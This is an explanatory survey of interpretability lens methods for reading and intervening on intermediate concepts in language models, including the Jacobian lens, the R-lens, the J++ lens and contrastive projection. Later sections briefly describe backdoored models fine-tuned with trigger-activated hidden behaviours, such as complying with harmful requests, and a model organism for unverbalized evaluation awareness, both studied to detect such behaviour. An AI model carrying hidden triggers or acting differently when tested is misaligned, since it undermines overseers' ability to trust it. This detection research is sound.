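The method also works for steps that aren't facts. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" made it write "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. In another test, the model had to choose between A and B after reading either that its last choice, A, had made it happy or that it had made it sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case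 and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these strategies reversed the choice in both cases.

Arithmetic is a more demanding test because inserting the same number at different steps should give different answers. The prompt for Sonnet 4.5 was "(4+17)*2+7=", which the model solves with 21 and 42 as intermediate results.

| Swap | Answer it should produce |
|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
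| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

Each swap made the expected answer the most likely output, up from a negligible probability. If the direction for 63 simply promoted one particular answer, the first two swaps should have had the same result. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to use representations that the lens directions miss.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked the timing without using lens directions. On Opus 4.5, they averaged the states over many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. With layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100, this edit changed the answer around layer 71, and the corresponding edit for 42 changed it around layer 79. The lens had ranked 21 and 42 first at these same depths.

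A swap could also succeed because the direction for the intermediate concept already contains some of the answer. If the "ant" direction overlapped with the "6" direction, for example, the swap could insert "6" without any further computation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers themselves at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Among the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median, which suggests that the model still had to compute the answer from the intermediate concept.

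A larger experiment applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match China. The earlier figures for countries and numbers come from this experiment, which also covered months and animals. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded. Most failures involved concepts whose lens direction was weakly present in the original state, especially number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them don't match those of the number tokens.

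### Splitting a probe into two parts

Lens swaps alone cannot show that lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a probe for each intermediate concept, such as China, without using the lens. They averaged the model's states over prompts with different hints at the concept and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts to get a direction that represents that concept.

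They split each probe into two parts. The first was the best approximation they could build from 25 Jacobian-lens directions with positive coefficients, and it typically explained 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. The second was the remainder. They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop questions.

| What they swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions of the two words | 60% |
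| Lens part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

The lens part worked as often as the raw lens directions, and more than twice as often as the much larger remainder. But the remainder still worked in 28% of cases. The model may have a second way to compute the answer, or later layers may detect the new concept in the remainder and write it back along the lens directions.

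The researchers tested this possibility by clamping. During the swap, they held the state's amounts of the relevant lens directions at their values from the original run, so the new concept could not return to them. Success fell to 6%, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect passed through the lens directions. But clamping also keeps the old concept in place along those directions, where it competes with the new one. The result shows that the lens directions prevail when they and the remainder carry different concepts, but the remainder might have more influence if the lens directions held no concept.

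### Readable but unused

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for cases where a concept is readable but the model doesn't rely on the readable part. They gave Claude four kinds of task on Spanish passages that never named the language. Across the tokens of the question, they swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
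| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

In the second task, "Hola" also became "Bonjour" and the peseta became the franc. Over eight passages in various languages, the outputs of the first two tasks changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while those of the other two hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four tasks, so someone reading the lens could not have told that the language representation affected only some of the outputs.

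The model clearly identified the text as Spanish when it continued the passage, but it did not need the lens direction at the question's tokens to do so. It may have relied on other directions, or on the passage's own tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would still continue the passage correctly if "Spanish" were removed from every position.

A related experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. When Claude had to state the width of a line, the lens showed numbers, and a swap from the forties to the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. When Claude only had to continue the text, it still broke the lines in the right place, but the lens showed no numbers and the swap had no effect. The swap's lack of effect adds little, because a swap does almost nothing when the state contains very little of either direction. The missing numbers are more informative,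 because they show that a model can use a quantity the lens doesn't display.

The model can use a concept at one token but not at another. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the state containing Dallas, along with similar questions about other US cities. The Jacobian lens showed "Texas" at the "Dallas" token from early layers on, and at the last token of the prompt from about layer 23. Using the Jacobian lens to swap the state for another at the city's token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with 38% for the logit lens and 0% for random edits. At the last token, the Jacobian-lens swap succeeded in at most 8% of pairs, although both lenses showed the state there. On the Dallas question, swapping Texas for California at the last token made the model output "California" instead of the capital, "Sacramento".

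Readability doesn't predict the effect of steering across models either. Ni and Zou had models answer two-hop questions, then showed them scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. When a model gave in, the Jacobian lens often still showed the intermediate concept behind its original answer. That concept was about equally readable in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. Steering toward it restored the original answer in 19% of cases on Qwen, compared with 9% for an unrelated concept. On Gemma, it did so in at most 4% of cases, no better than the unrelated concept. Steering directly toward the original answer worked in at least 66% of cases on every model tested, so the steering method doesn't explain the failure on Gemma. The Qwen result is tentative because Ni and Zou chose the best steering strength after running the tests, and the result's uncertainty range touches that of the unrelated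 concept.

Neither kind of readout proves that the model uses the concept shown. A projection can show a word that later layers ignore. An averaged gradient can too, because the average describes a state's usual effect across many texts. The Jacobian lens gives researchers better directions for testing whether the model uses a concept, but they still have to run the test.

### Changing the words or changing the reasoning

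A lens direction is built to promote a word, so editing it may change only the words the model outputs. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby". The swap may have changed the model's internal choice of sport, or it may only have made the word "Rugby" more likely. Two-hop swaps avoid this problem by scoring an answer that isn't one of the swapped words. The problem returns in longer outputs, because a word that steering puts into the text can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

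In one experiment, ablating a word's lens direction made the model *more* likely to say the word, which is the clearest evidence that these directions do more than promote words. Each of 63 prompts hinted at a concept, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. In one task the model had to name the country described, and in the other it had to name a different country. Ablating "France" at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. When the ablation was at layers 38 to 54, the model could still name the country described, but it failed to avoid that country about five times as often. The model seems to need the earlier representation to identify which word to avoid. A perturbation of the same size along the direction of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

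Gurnee and colleagues ablated many lens directions at once. At each position they removed the ten most active directions, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens in an ordinary run, to avoid removing words the model was about to output. The version that covered the most layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

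### States the model never produces

Even a swap that produces a newly computed answer may do so by a route the model never takes on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a route a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states but affects the output under an intervention. In the earlier swap example, suppose the amount of "ant" never exceeds 3 on ordinary text, and some later neuron activates only above 3 and promotes "6". The ordinary swap sets the amount to 2, so the neuron stays inactive. The double-strength swap sets it to 3.5, which activates the neuron, and the model may then answer "6" for a reason unrelated to how it normally counts legs.

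In a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added units with thresholds just above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the models behaved as before. After each successful intervention, they switched the planted units off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

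Measuring how far the edited state lies from natural ones did not work as a way to detect these cases. Liu and Chen scored detectors by the probability that they rank a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were.

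A test on the later layers did better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

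On unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task for one method, which searches for a direction that changes the answer. Liu and Chen had excluded from that search the directions where they expected the genuine signal. Their test can miss pathways whose neurons stay within their normal range, so these figures do not rule out the problem.

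Liu and Chen did not test lens swaps, but lens directions should be less prone to this problem than directions found by such a search. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes worked mainly through those pathways. A lens direction comes from ordinary text, and nobody optimizes it to make a particular swap succeed. But increasing the strength of a swap until it works is itself a small search and carries some of the same risk.

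### The dispute over subspace patching

Several years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had warned about patches along a single direction. Their toy network copies a number *x*. Its hidden values are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The output ignores the first value and the second is always 0, so only the third transmits the number.

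Suppose we run the network on 5 and patch the result into a run on 1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch's direction doesn't involve the third value, even though the patch appears to show where the network stores *x*. The first value differs between the two runs, so it determines the size of the patch. The second value, which is dormant in ordinary runs, carries the change to the output.

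Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report examples in GPT-2. One was a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the positions of names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. They expect such directions to be common inside MLPs, because the matrix that maps an MLP's hidden activations to its smaller output ignores many directions in those activations. They consider patches to the residual stream, where lens swaps are made, less prone to the problem.

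In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the term "illusion" and to the test behind it. The test removes the part of a direction that the next matrix maps to zero, then checks whether patching along the rest still works. In the toy network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), and patching along it changes the output from 1 to 5. The part left after the removal is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it changes the output only from 1 to 1.8. The test therefore classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

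Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. In the MLPs, the patches changed the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on changes in the gap between two logits. Wu and colleagues take the low success rate to mean that the search found no relevant structure. They would regard a well-supported example as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure.

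Their objection to the test is convincing, since the test rejects a direction everyone agrees is correct. But the original warning still applies to claims about what a model normally does. The toy network never uses its second value on ordinary inputs, so a patch that works through this value misrepresents how the network copies *x*, whether or not one calls it an illusion. Liu and Chen's low rates on unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that such cases, or at least those their method can detect, are uncommon in practice.

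### Controls for a sound test

A convincing test of whether a model uses what a lens shows needs controls for each of these problems:

- Use prompts that the model answers correctly, and choose the layer and strength on different prompts from those used for scoring. When Zahedi and colleagues chose the best layer on half of their pairs and scored the other half, their success rates changed by at most 5 percentage points.
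- Repeat the edit with random directions of the same size and with an unrelated concept from the same category. Random directions restored more answers as Ni and Zou increased the steering strength, so the control needs to cover every strength used.
- Include an edit that ought to work, such as copying the whole state from another prompt. If that fails too, a failed swap says little about the concept.
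- Score an answer that has to be computed from the new concept, and try the same swap on several different questions.
- Vary the layer and the token position, and compare the results with a swap of the answer itself.
- Confirm the result with a direction that doesn't come from the lens, such as a probe or the average difference between two sets of prompts.
- Report the weakest edit that works, and check whether the effect survives when later neurons stay within their normal ranges.
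- When testing the part of a state outside the lens directions, clamp the lens coordinates so that the concept can't return to them.
- Test both removing and inserting the concept. Self-repair, or a second copy of the information elsewhere, can hide the effect of removing it.

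## Reducing noise in early-layer readouts

In roughly the first third of a model, the readouts of the original lenses are mostly noise, and some researchers leave these layers out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which looks for internal signs that a model recognizes a test, averages its readouts over layers 24 to 58 of the 63 that have a Jacobian lens. This range is based on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which places the most useful layers between 38% and 92% of a model's depth.

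Early-layer readouts may be noisy because the model is still working out what the input means, so its states contain nothing wordlike yet. Or the content may be there and the lens fails to find it. We can't tell which is right from the Jacobian lens alone, because both explanations predict the same results. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* notes that the layers with interpretable readouts are also the ones where edits along lens directions have strong effects. We would expect this if early layers had no wordlike content, but also if the lens assigned the wrong directions to words in those layers, since its readouts would then be noise and edits along the same directions would do little.

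Two earlier results are indirect evidence that the lens fails in early layers. The error analysis by Yan and colleagues implies that the lens should be least accurate in these layers, whatever they contain. Shone and Dunlap found stable neuron outputs, which would be surprising if early layers used an entirely different kind of representation.

### The R-lens

The R-lens, released in August 2026, tests the second explanation. Its developers suspected that errors build up as the backward pass crosses more layers. If each layer exaggerated a derivative by 5%, the result would be 1.6 times its true value after ten layers and 7 times after forty. They kept the Jacobian lens's method but replaced parts of the backward pass with the relevance rules that RelP uses for single prompts.

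The first rule holds the normalization's divisor constant. Each layer normalizes a copy of the state before reading it. Suppose the normalization divides a state by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the state doesn't change this result, so the true derivative is 0 for any small change that points the same way as the state. A concept that already makes up most of the state therefore seems to have almost no influence through that layer. With the divisor fixed at 5, adding (0.3, 0.4) changes the normalized state by (0.06, 0.08) instead of leaving it unchanged.

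The second rule detaches the factor by which an activation function such as SiLU multiplies its input. At an input of −3, the rule gives a slope of about 0.05, while the true slope is −0.09. The true slope is negative below about −1.28 and positive above it, so similar inputs can have slopes of opposite sign.

In a gated MLP, the model then multiplies two signals, and the third rule gives each half the relevance. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each signal by its ordinary derivative and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which counts the product twice. Halving both terms brings the total back to 6.

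Some large models are mixtures of experts, which need a further rule. Each layer has many MLPs (the experts), and a small router chooses a few of them for each token and weights their outputs. The developers apply the three rules inside every expert and freeze the routing, so the backward pass ignores how a small change to the state would alter the choice of experts. Attention and the linear layers keep their ordinary gradients.

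None of this affects the forward run. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the collection that contains the fitted matrices, the model's internal values are identical for the two lenses, so any difference in their readouts comes from the backward pass. The collection also reports that on two mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the developers multiplied the gradient through the always-active expert by 4. The rules don't require this adjustment, but it gave the best readouts of the settings the developers tried.

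### Results by model size

The developers compared the lenses on the same kinds of prompt as the original tests of known intermediate concepts, but left out order of operations. They measured how often the concept appeared in the top ten at each layer, then averaged over layers. Unlike the original score, this average is higher when a lens finds the concept at earlier layers.

The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better on every other model, both over the first half of the layers and over all layers. The advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

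The number of layers doesn't seem to explain the gains better than the number of parameters does, though it should if errors simply built up from layer to layer. The collection's settings imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models have 64. The Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters both have 32 layers, yet the smaller one is presumably the ordinary model that showed no gain. The special setting for DeepSeek-V4-Flash may account for some of its lead, but it doesn't guarantee a gain, since the other model that received it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is the smallest mixture of experts in the collection.

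Individual prompts show how large the difference can be:

| Token where the lens is applied | Concept | R-lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jordan", in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | basketball | Appears at layer 4 | Appears at layer 20 |
| "sushi", in a question about the capital of its country of origin | Japan | Appears at layer 2 | Appears at layer 14 |
| "aganst", a misspelling | against | First at layer 4 | Never appears |
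| "Verona" | Italy | First around layer 5 | Ranks below 1,000 |

The R-lens also produced far fewer tokens that seemed unrelated to the prompt, such as rows of asterisks or the fragment "zinho". Where it didn't find an intermediate concept, it often showed the current word or a related one, such as "fifth" after "fourth".

A separate team also found an advantage in the middle layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a method for reading concepts that span several tokens. The method uses a lens to find possible first tokens, such as "black", has the model complete them into candidates such as "black hole", and scores each candidate against the original state. On 2,400 prompts, averaged over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the correct concept reached the top ten in 54.5% of cases with the R-lens and 36.6% with the Jacobian lens.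 When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases on every model. The main obstacle was therefore generating the right candidate, which depends on the first tokens that the lens finds.

The developers fitted both lenses on only 25 texts, which may exaggerate the early-layer results. The fits on GPT-2 Medium showed that early layers can need far more texts than later ones. If the relevance rules make the derivatives vary less between texts, they would help most when the sample is small. A fairer test would fit both lenses on 1,000 texts. A small sample can't explain all of the noise, though, because Claude's early readouts were poor even with the default fit of 1,000 texts.

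### Why an altered derivative can work better

The developers also tested the lenses by ablation. They took 30 multihop questions and removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the states at the second-to-last token, either in the first half of the layers or in all of them. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the ablation, and a language model graded them. On nearly all models, accuracy fell much more after removing the R-lens direction than after removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. The two smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions, but only when the ablation was limited to the first half of the layers.

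This is puzzling at first, because we might expect the Jacobian lens to give directions with more causal influence. It averages true derivatives, which describe the effects of small changes, while the R-lens averages quantities that no longer describe those effects.

An ablation is a large change, so the local derivative can mispredict its effect. In the toy spider layer, the derivative at *s* = 3 is 0, but removing "spider" lowers the logit of "8" by 6. Dividing the layer's output by its input gives 6 / 3 = 2, and multiplying this ratio by the input predicts the effect exactly, since 2 × 3 = 6. The rules for normalization and activation functions also replace the local slope with the ratio of output to input.

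Halving can help for the same reason. Suppose "spider" drives both signals in a gated MLP, so that the output is *s* × *s*. At *s* = 1, the derivative is 2, but removing "spider" lowers the output by only 1. The halving rule gives the correct value of 1. If "spider" drove only one signal, the ordinary derivative would be correct, and halving it would make it too small.

So the R-lens may describe the effect of removing a concept better than the Jacobian lens does, but the effect of a small nudge less well. If this is right, the Jacobian lens should still predict the effects of very weak steering more accurately, which would be easy to test. In practice, the R-lens never matches the effect of removal exactly, because it averages its ratios over other texts and its rules don't change attention.

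Ablating a direction can also have a larger effect because later layers amplify that direction, whether or not the model needs the concept. The developers have some evidence against this explanation for the R-lens. They found that the next MLP amplifies R-lens and Jacobian lens directions by similar amounts, but they measured only this one step in one model, Qwen3.6-27B. Ablating the R-lens directions of unrelated words would be a better control. Swapping "Japan" for "Italy" in an early layer and checking whether the model answers "Rome" would be better still.

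The result suggests that taking the later layers into account matters more than using the exact derivative. The R-lens accounts for these layers with a deliberately altered gradient.

### Do early layers contain words?

The developers say the R-lens shows that it is "clearly false" that early layers contain nothing a lens could find. Their evidence supports this for the larger models. It is hard to see how a lens could rank "against" first on one prompt and "Italy" first on another without information from the state, although a lens that favoured certain words on every prompt could produce a few of the hits in the table.

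They also compared the lenses with trained classifiers. For a category such as athletes, they trained a linear classifier to tell ten famous examples apart and found the earliest layer at which it was at least 99% accurate. The R-lens usually found the concept at a later layer than the classifier, but much closer to the classifier's layer than the Jacobian lens did. For landmarks, the R-lens found the concept before the classifier did, so the classifier doesn't set a strict limit on how early a lens can find a concept. A classifier could also succeed just by recognizing the names, so its accuracy doesn't show that the state represents a concept such as "basketball".

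It is less clear what kind of content the R-lens finds. Most of the examples involve close associates of the current word, which may follow almost directly from its embedding. The R-lens shows "Japan" at "sushi" by layer 2, so the information is available early, but the model may not start working out the capital until much later. One observation, from a single multihop prompt, suggests that the R-lens may find more than close associates. It showed a Chinese token meaning "what is this?" at layer 6, when the model was apparently working on the question.

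The first explanation could therefore still be true in a weaker form. Early layers may contain words without using them as flexibly as Gurnee and colleagues found in the middle of the model. Testing this would require repeating the swap experiments with R-lens directions in early layers and checking whether one edit changes the answers to several different questions. Both explanations also remain open for the smallest models because they showed no gain.

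The boundaries between stages of the model also depend partly on the lens. The developers measured how similar the arrangement of lens directions was from layer to layer in Qwen3.6-27B. They found four or five distinct bands of layers with the Jacobian lens and two or three with the R-lens.

In most cases, the concept also appears in later layers, where the Jacobian lens finds it too. The R-lens is then mainly useful for tracking when the concept appears. It is more useful for detection when a concept is present only in early layers. For example, in a prompt that briefly mentioned Albert Einstein, "physicists" was in the R-lens's top ten from about layer 6 to layer 17, but the Jacobian lens didn't show it.

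### The J++ lens

The R-lens still gives every source position equal weight, even those with very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the J++ lens in October 2026 to reduce the influence of these positions. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the fitting in detail. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Sort the model's states into eight clusters, so that similar states fall together.
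2. Average the Jacobian separately over each cluster, using the R-lens's rules in the backward pass.
3. Combine the eight matrices into one, *J*⁺⁺ = *w*₁*J*₁ + … + *w*₈*J*₈, with learned weights that can be negative.

A filter then removes spurious tokens from the readouts. The clusters are not used after fitting, so reading a state takes no more computation than with the Jacobian lens.

Learning the weights requires questions with a labelled intermediate step. An example is "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", with "heart" as the label. The procedure takes questions that the model answers correctly and adjusts the weights until the lens shows the labelled steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. Across their tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens did,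 though they caution that the work is preliminary.

Petrowitsch and colleagues independently tested several lenses on Qwen3.5-4B. They fine-tuned the model to have hidden behaviours, each switched on by a trigger in the prompt, and used the lenses to convert the resulting weight changes into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the J++ lens put a word that named the behaviour in the top ten. It ranked that word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11. One weakness of the Jacobian lens in this test was that it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

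The R-lens's rules alone probably gave no gain on a model this small, so much of the improvement may come from the clusters and weights. This comparison is loose because it involves two different tasks.

The J++ lens's learned weights weaken one of the original arguments for the Jacobian lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens isn't fitted to produce any particular readout, so when it shows "spider", nobody has trained it to. The J++ lens is fitted to show the steps that people expect, so its weights could favour plausible readouts over faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same objection to scoring explanations against human answers. Good results on intermediate-step questions are also weaker evidence for a lens whose weights were learned on such questions.

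However, each layer has only eight weights, while each matrix for Qwen3.5-4B has about 6.5 million entries. The weights can select among averaged Jacobians but can't fit the lens to individual words. The results on hidden behaviours are also reassuring, because the questions used to learn the weights were unrelated to those behaviours. Yan and colleagues' filter, which keeps only the largest Jacobians, avoids the issue because it needs no labels.

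Negative weights also mean that the combined matrix is no longer an average of causal effects, so researchers need interventions to show that its directions matter. Suppose one cluster's matrix gives "spider" a score of 2 and the comma a score of 5, while another's gives them 0.5 and 5. Subtracting the second from the first leaves "spider" with 1.5 and the comma with 0. The readout is better, but it omits a real effect, since a small change to the state did promote commas in both clusters.

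### Subtracting one readout from another

Subtraction can also clean up a readout without any gradients. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, runs a model on two closely matched prompts, subtracts one state from the other at the same layer and position, and projects the difference through the unembedding:

W_U(*h*₁ − *h*₂).

Because the unembedding is a matrix, this equals the difference between the two sets of logits, apart from the final normalization, which Tuomi leaves out. Whatever the prompts share cancels. With made-up scores for the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was":

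| Token | "hot dog" | "cold dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| more | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| crispy | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Paw | 1 | 4 | −3 |

"More" ranks first for either prompt alone, but "crispy" ranks first for the difference, and "Paw" ranks first when the subtraction is reversed. The real readouts on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, followed this pattern. The logit lens showed mostly words like "not" and "more" for both prompts. The difference showed food words such as "fried" and "crispy" from layer 8 on, and the reversed difference showed words related to animals.

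Layer 8 is a quarter of the way through the model, where lenses usually produce noise, but here a projection finds wordlike content. That content was already at least partly in the unembedding's coordinates, but generic words obscured it. This is further evidence that the lens can cause the noise, and it shows that correcting the lens doesn't always require a gradient.

The method depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and Tuomi gives three rules for choosing them. The first is to place the difference between the prompts several tokens in, after a shared opening. At layer 8, the first token's state is about twenty times as large as the others, so even a trivial difference there can dominate. Changing "The" to "the" in only one of the hot dog prompts moved the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 from near the top to around twelfth place.

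The second rule is to use the same word at the position being read. Tuomi compared sentences about reading a novel with sentences about watching a lecture, each ending in "boring" or "dull". When both ended in "dull", the difference showed "novels" and "literary" on one side and "seminar" on the other. When the endings differed, suffixes such as "ly" and "ers" appeared in place of these words until the last few layers.

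The third is to choose prompts that lead to the same next token. After both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is". Subtracting one representation from the other cancels this prediction and leaves words about places on one side and money on the other. The model presumably uses this information at a later position. At "is", the difference shows possible answers, such as "Tokyo" and "yen". The Jacobian lens finds such stored content by averaging over effects on later positions, while contrastive projection requires the researcher to find a suitable second prompt.

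The method's main limitation is that a concept both prompts share disappears from the difference, so a researcher who doesn't know what to look for may choose a pair that hides it. Subtracting the average state over 100 ordinary sentences avoids the need for a matched prompt, but it removes only generic content. For the hot dog prompt, food words then became visible around layer 24, too late to help with early layers. A single pair of prompts can also differ in several ways. To isolate edibility, Tuomi suggests comparing "hot dog" with "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog" and averaging the differences.

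The published examples are the most illustrative of several hundred, and many other projections gave no legible words. Activation patching confirmed the mechanism behind the hot dog readout in Phi-2. In two other models, Tuomi checked only that readouts and classifiers could recover the same distinction. The words also varied across five networks that differed only in their random initialization. The top ten tokens for the same contrast had an average overlap of 0.08, although every network made the distinction.

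One could combine the approaches by passing the difference between two states through a Jacobian lens before the unembedding. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried something similar, using the difference between a fine-tuned model's states and those of its base model on the same text. Both the Jacobian lens and the J++ lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did when the hidden behaviour was a fixed reply or a favoured topic, but not when it was compliance with harmful requests.

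## Comparing lenses across models

Most of the results so far come from Claude or from one open model at a time. When two models give different results, the cause may be a difference in the models, the lenses, the questions or the words in each vocabulary. A fair comparison keeps everything except the model as similar as possible.

### Making the comparison fair

Layer numbers don't correspond between models. Layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but less than a third of the way through a 64-layer one, so researchers compare layers at the same relative depth. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) samples 16 evenly spaced layers from each of 23 language models from five families, with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. It fits every lens by the same recipe on passages from the same corpus.

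Models also differ in vocabulary, so a concept that is one token in one model may be three in another, where the lens can't show it whole. Murphy and Brostow used only words that are single tokens in all five model families. Together with some other filters, this left 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. Tokenization can also distort how answers are scored. Qwen models sometimes begin "Strawberry" with the token "S", so a test that checks only the first token marks a correct answer wrong.

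It makes sense to test each model only on questions it answers correctly, because a model that can't answer a question may never represent the intermediate concept, and the concept's absence from the readout is then no evidence against the lens. But this gives weaker models easier questions, which they may answer without the intermediate step. Using only questions that all the models answer correctly, if any exist, avoids this difference.

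Comparing the lens directions themselves takes more care, because each model has its own coordinate system. Suppose two models assign these directions to three words:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| puppy | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| tax | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Model 2 is model 1 rotated by 90 degrees, so each word's two directions are at right angles and comparing them directly gives a similarity of 0. Yet the words are arranged identically in both models, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 for "dog" and "puppy", 0.6 for "puppy" and "tax", and 0 for "dog" and "tax". Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing the tables of similarities within each model. It is 1 when the two tables are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

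A lens should also come from the exact checkpoint under study. *Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens*, an informal release, compares lenses for two versions of Laguna-XS, a mixture-of-experts model with about 33 billion parameters. With both lenses fitted on the same 200 texts, the typical CKA between versions was only 0.638, compared with 0.993 when a single version's lens was refitted on different texts. The two versions' unembedding rows for the same word were nearly at right angles, so a lens for one version would presumably give nonsense on the other. Fine-tuning can change much less, since Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens for LLaMA also worked on Vicuna. But a version number or a label such as "base" or "instruction-tuned" doesn't show how much has changed.

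### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

For a review of the Anthropic study, Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They fitted the Jacobian lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens, using the penultimate layer as the target and skipping the first four positions. Most of the texts came from the Pile, a public collection of training text. A coding agent given the paper did most of this work well, though Nanda recommends checking such work carefully.

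The main findings about the lens reproduced, with at least one difference. On Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, but on some of the Qwen prompts the two swaps were about equally effective. One possible explanation is that the directions for "France" and "Paris" share a general "Frenchness", which the model could combine with a request for a capital city without first working out the country. Nanda considers this unlikely for Claude, but the swaps can't rule it out on those Qwen prompts.

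A separate fit to the same model, on 1,000 texts, gives some idea of where its readable layers begin. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used a prompt about what the largest land animal eats and counted related concepts that the model never wrote, such as "mammal" and "vegetation". It found none below layer 20, 31% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues put the start of Claude's most useful layers at 38%.

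Nanda's team also found that the lens showed four Chinese tokens on ambiguous text, which the Claude study had not reported. The tokens mean roughly "what meaning", "this sentence" and, in two wordings, "what does it mean". The researchers first noticed them at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The text looks like prose until the line break suggests a song or a poem, and "song" or "poem" appeared in the readout shortly after the Chinese tokens. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became less prominent and the genre appeared earlier. The Chinese tokens also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and short, unclear sentences, but much less often on Wikipedia articles.

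Steering the state away from these tokens made Qwen worse at recognizing the context of ambiguous text. This is some evidence that the model uses them, but steering can also simply damage a model. The researchers call the results preliminary.

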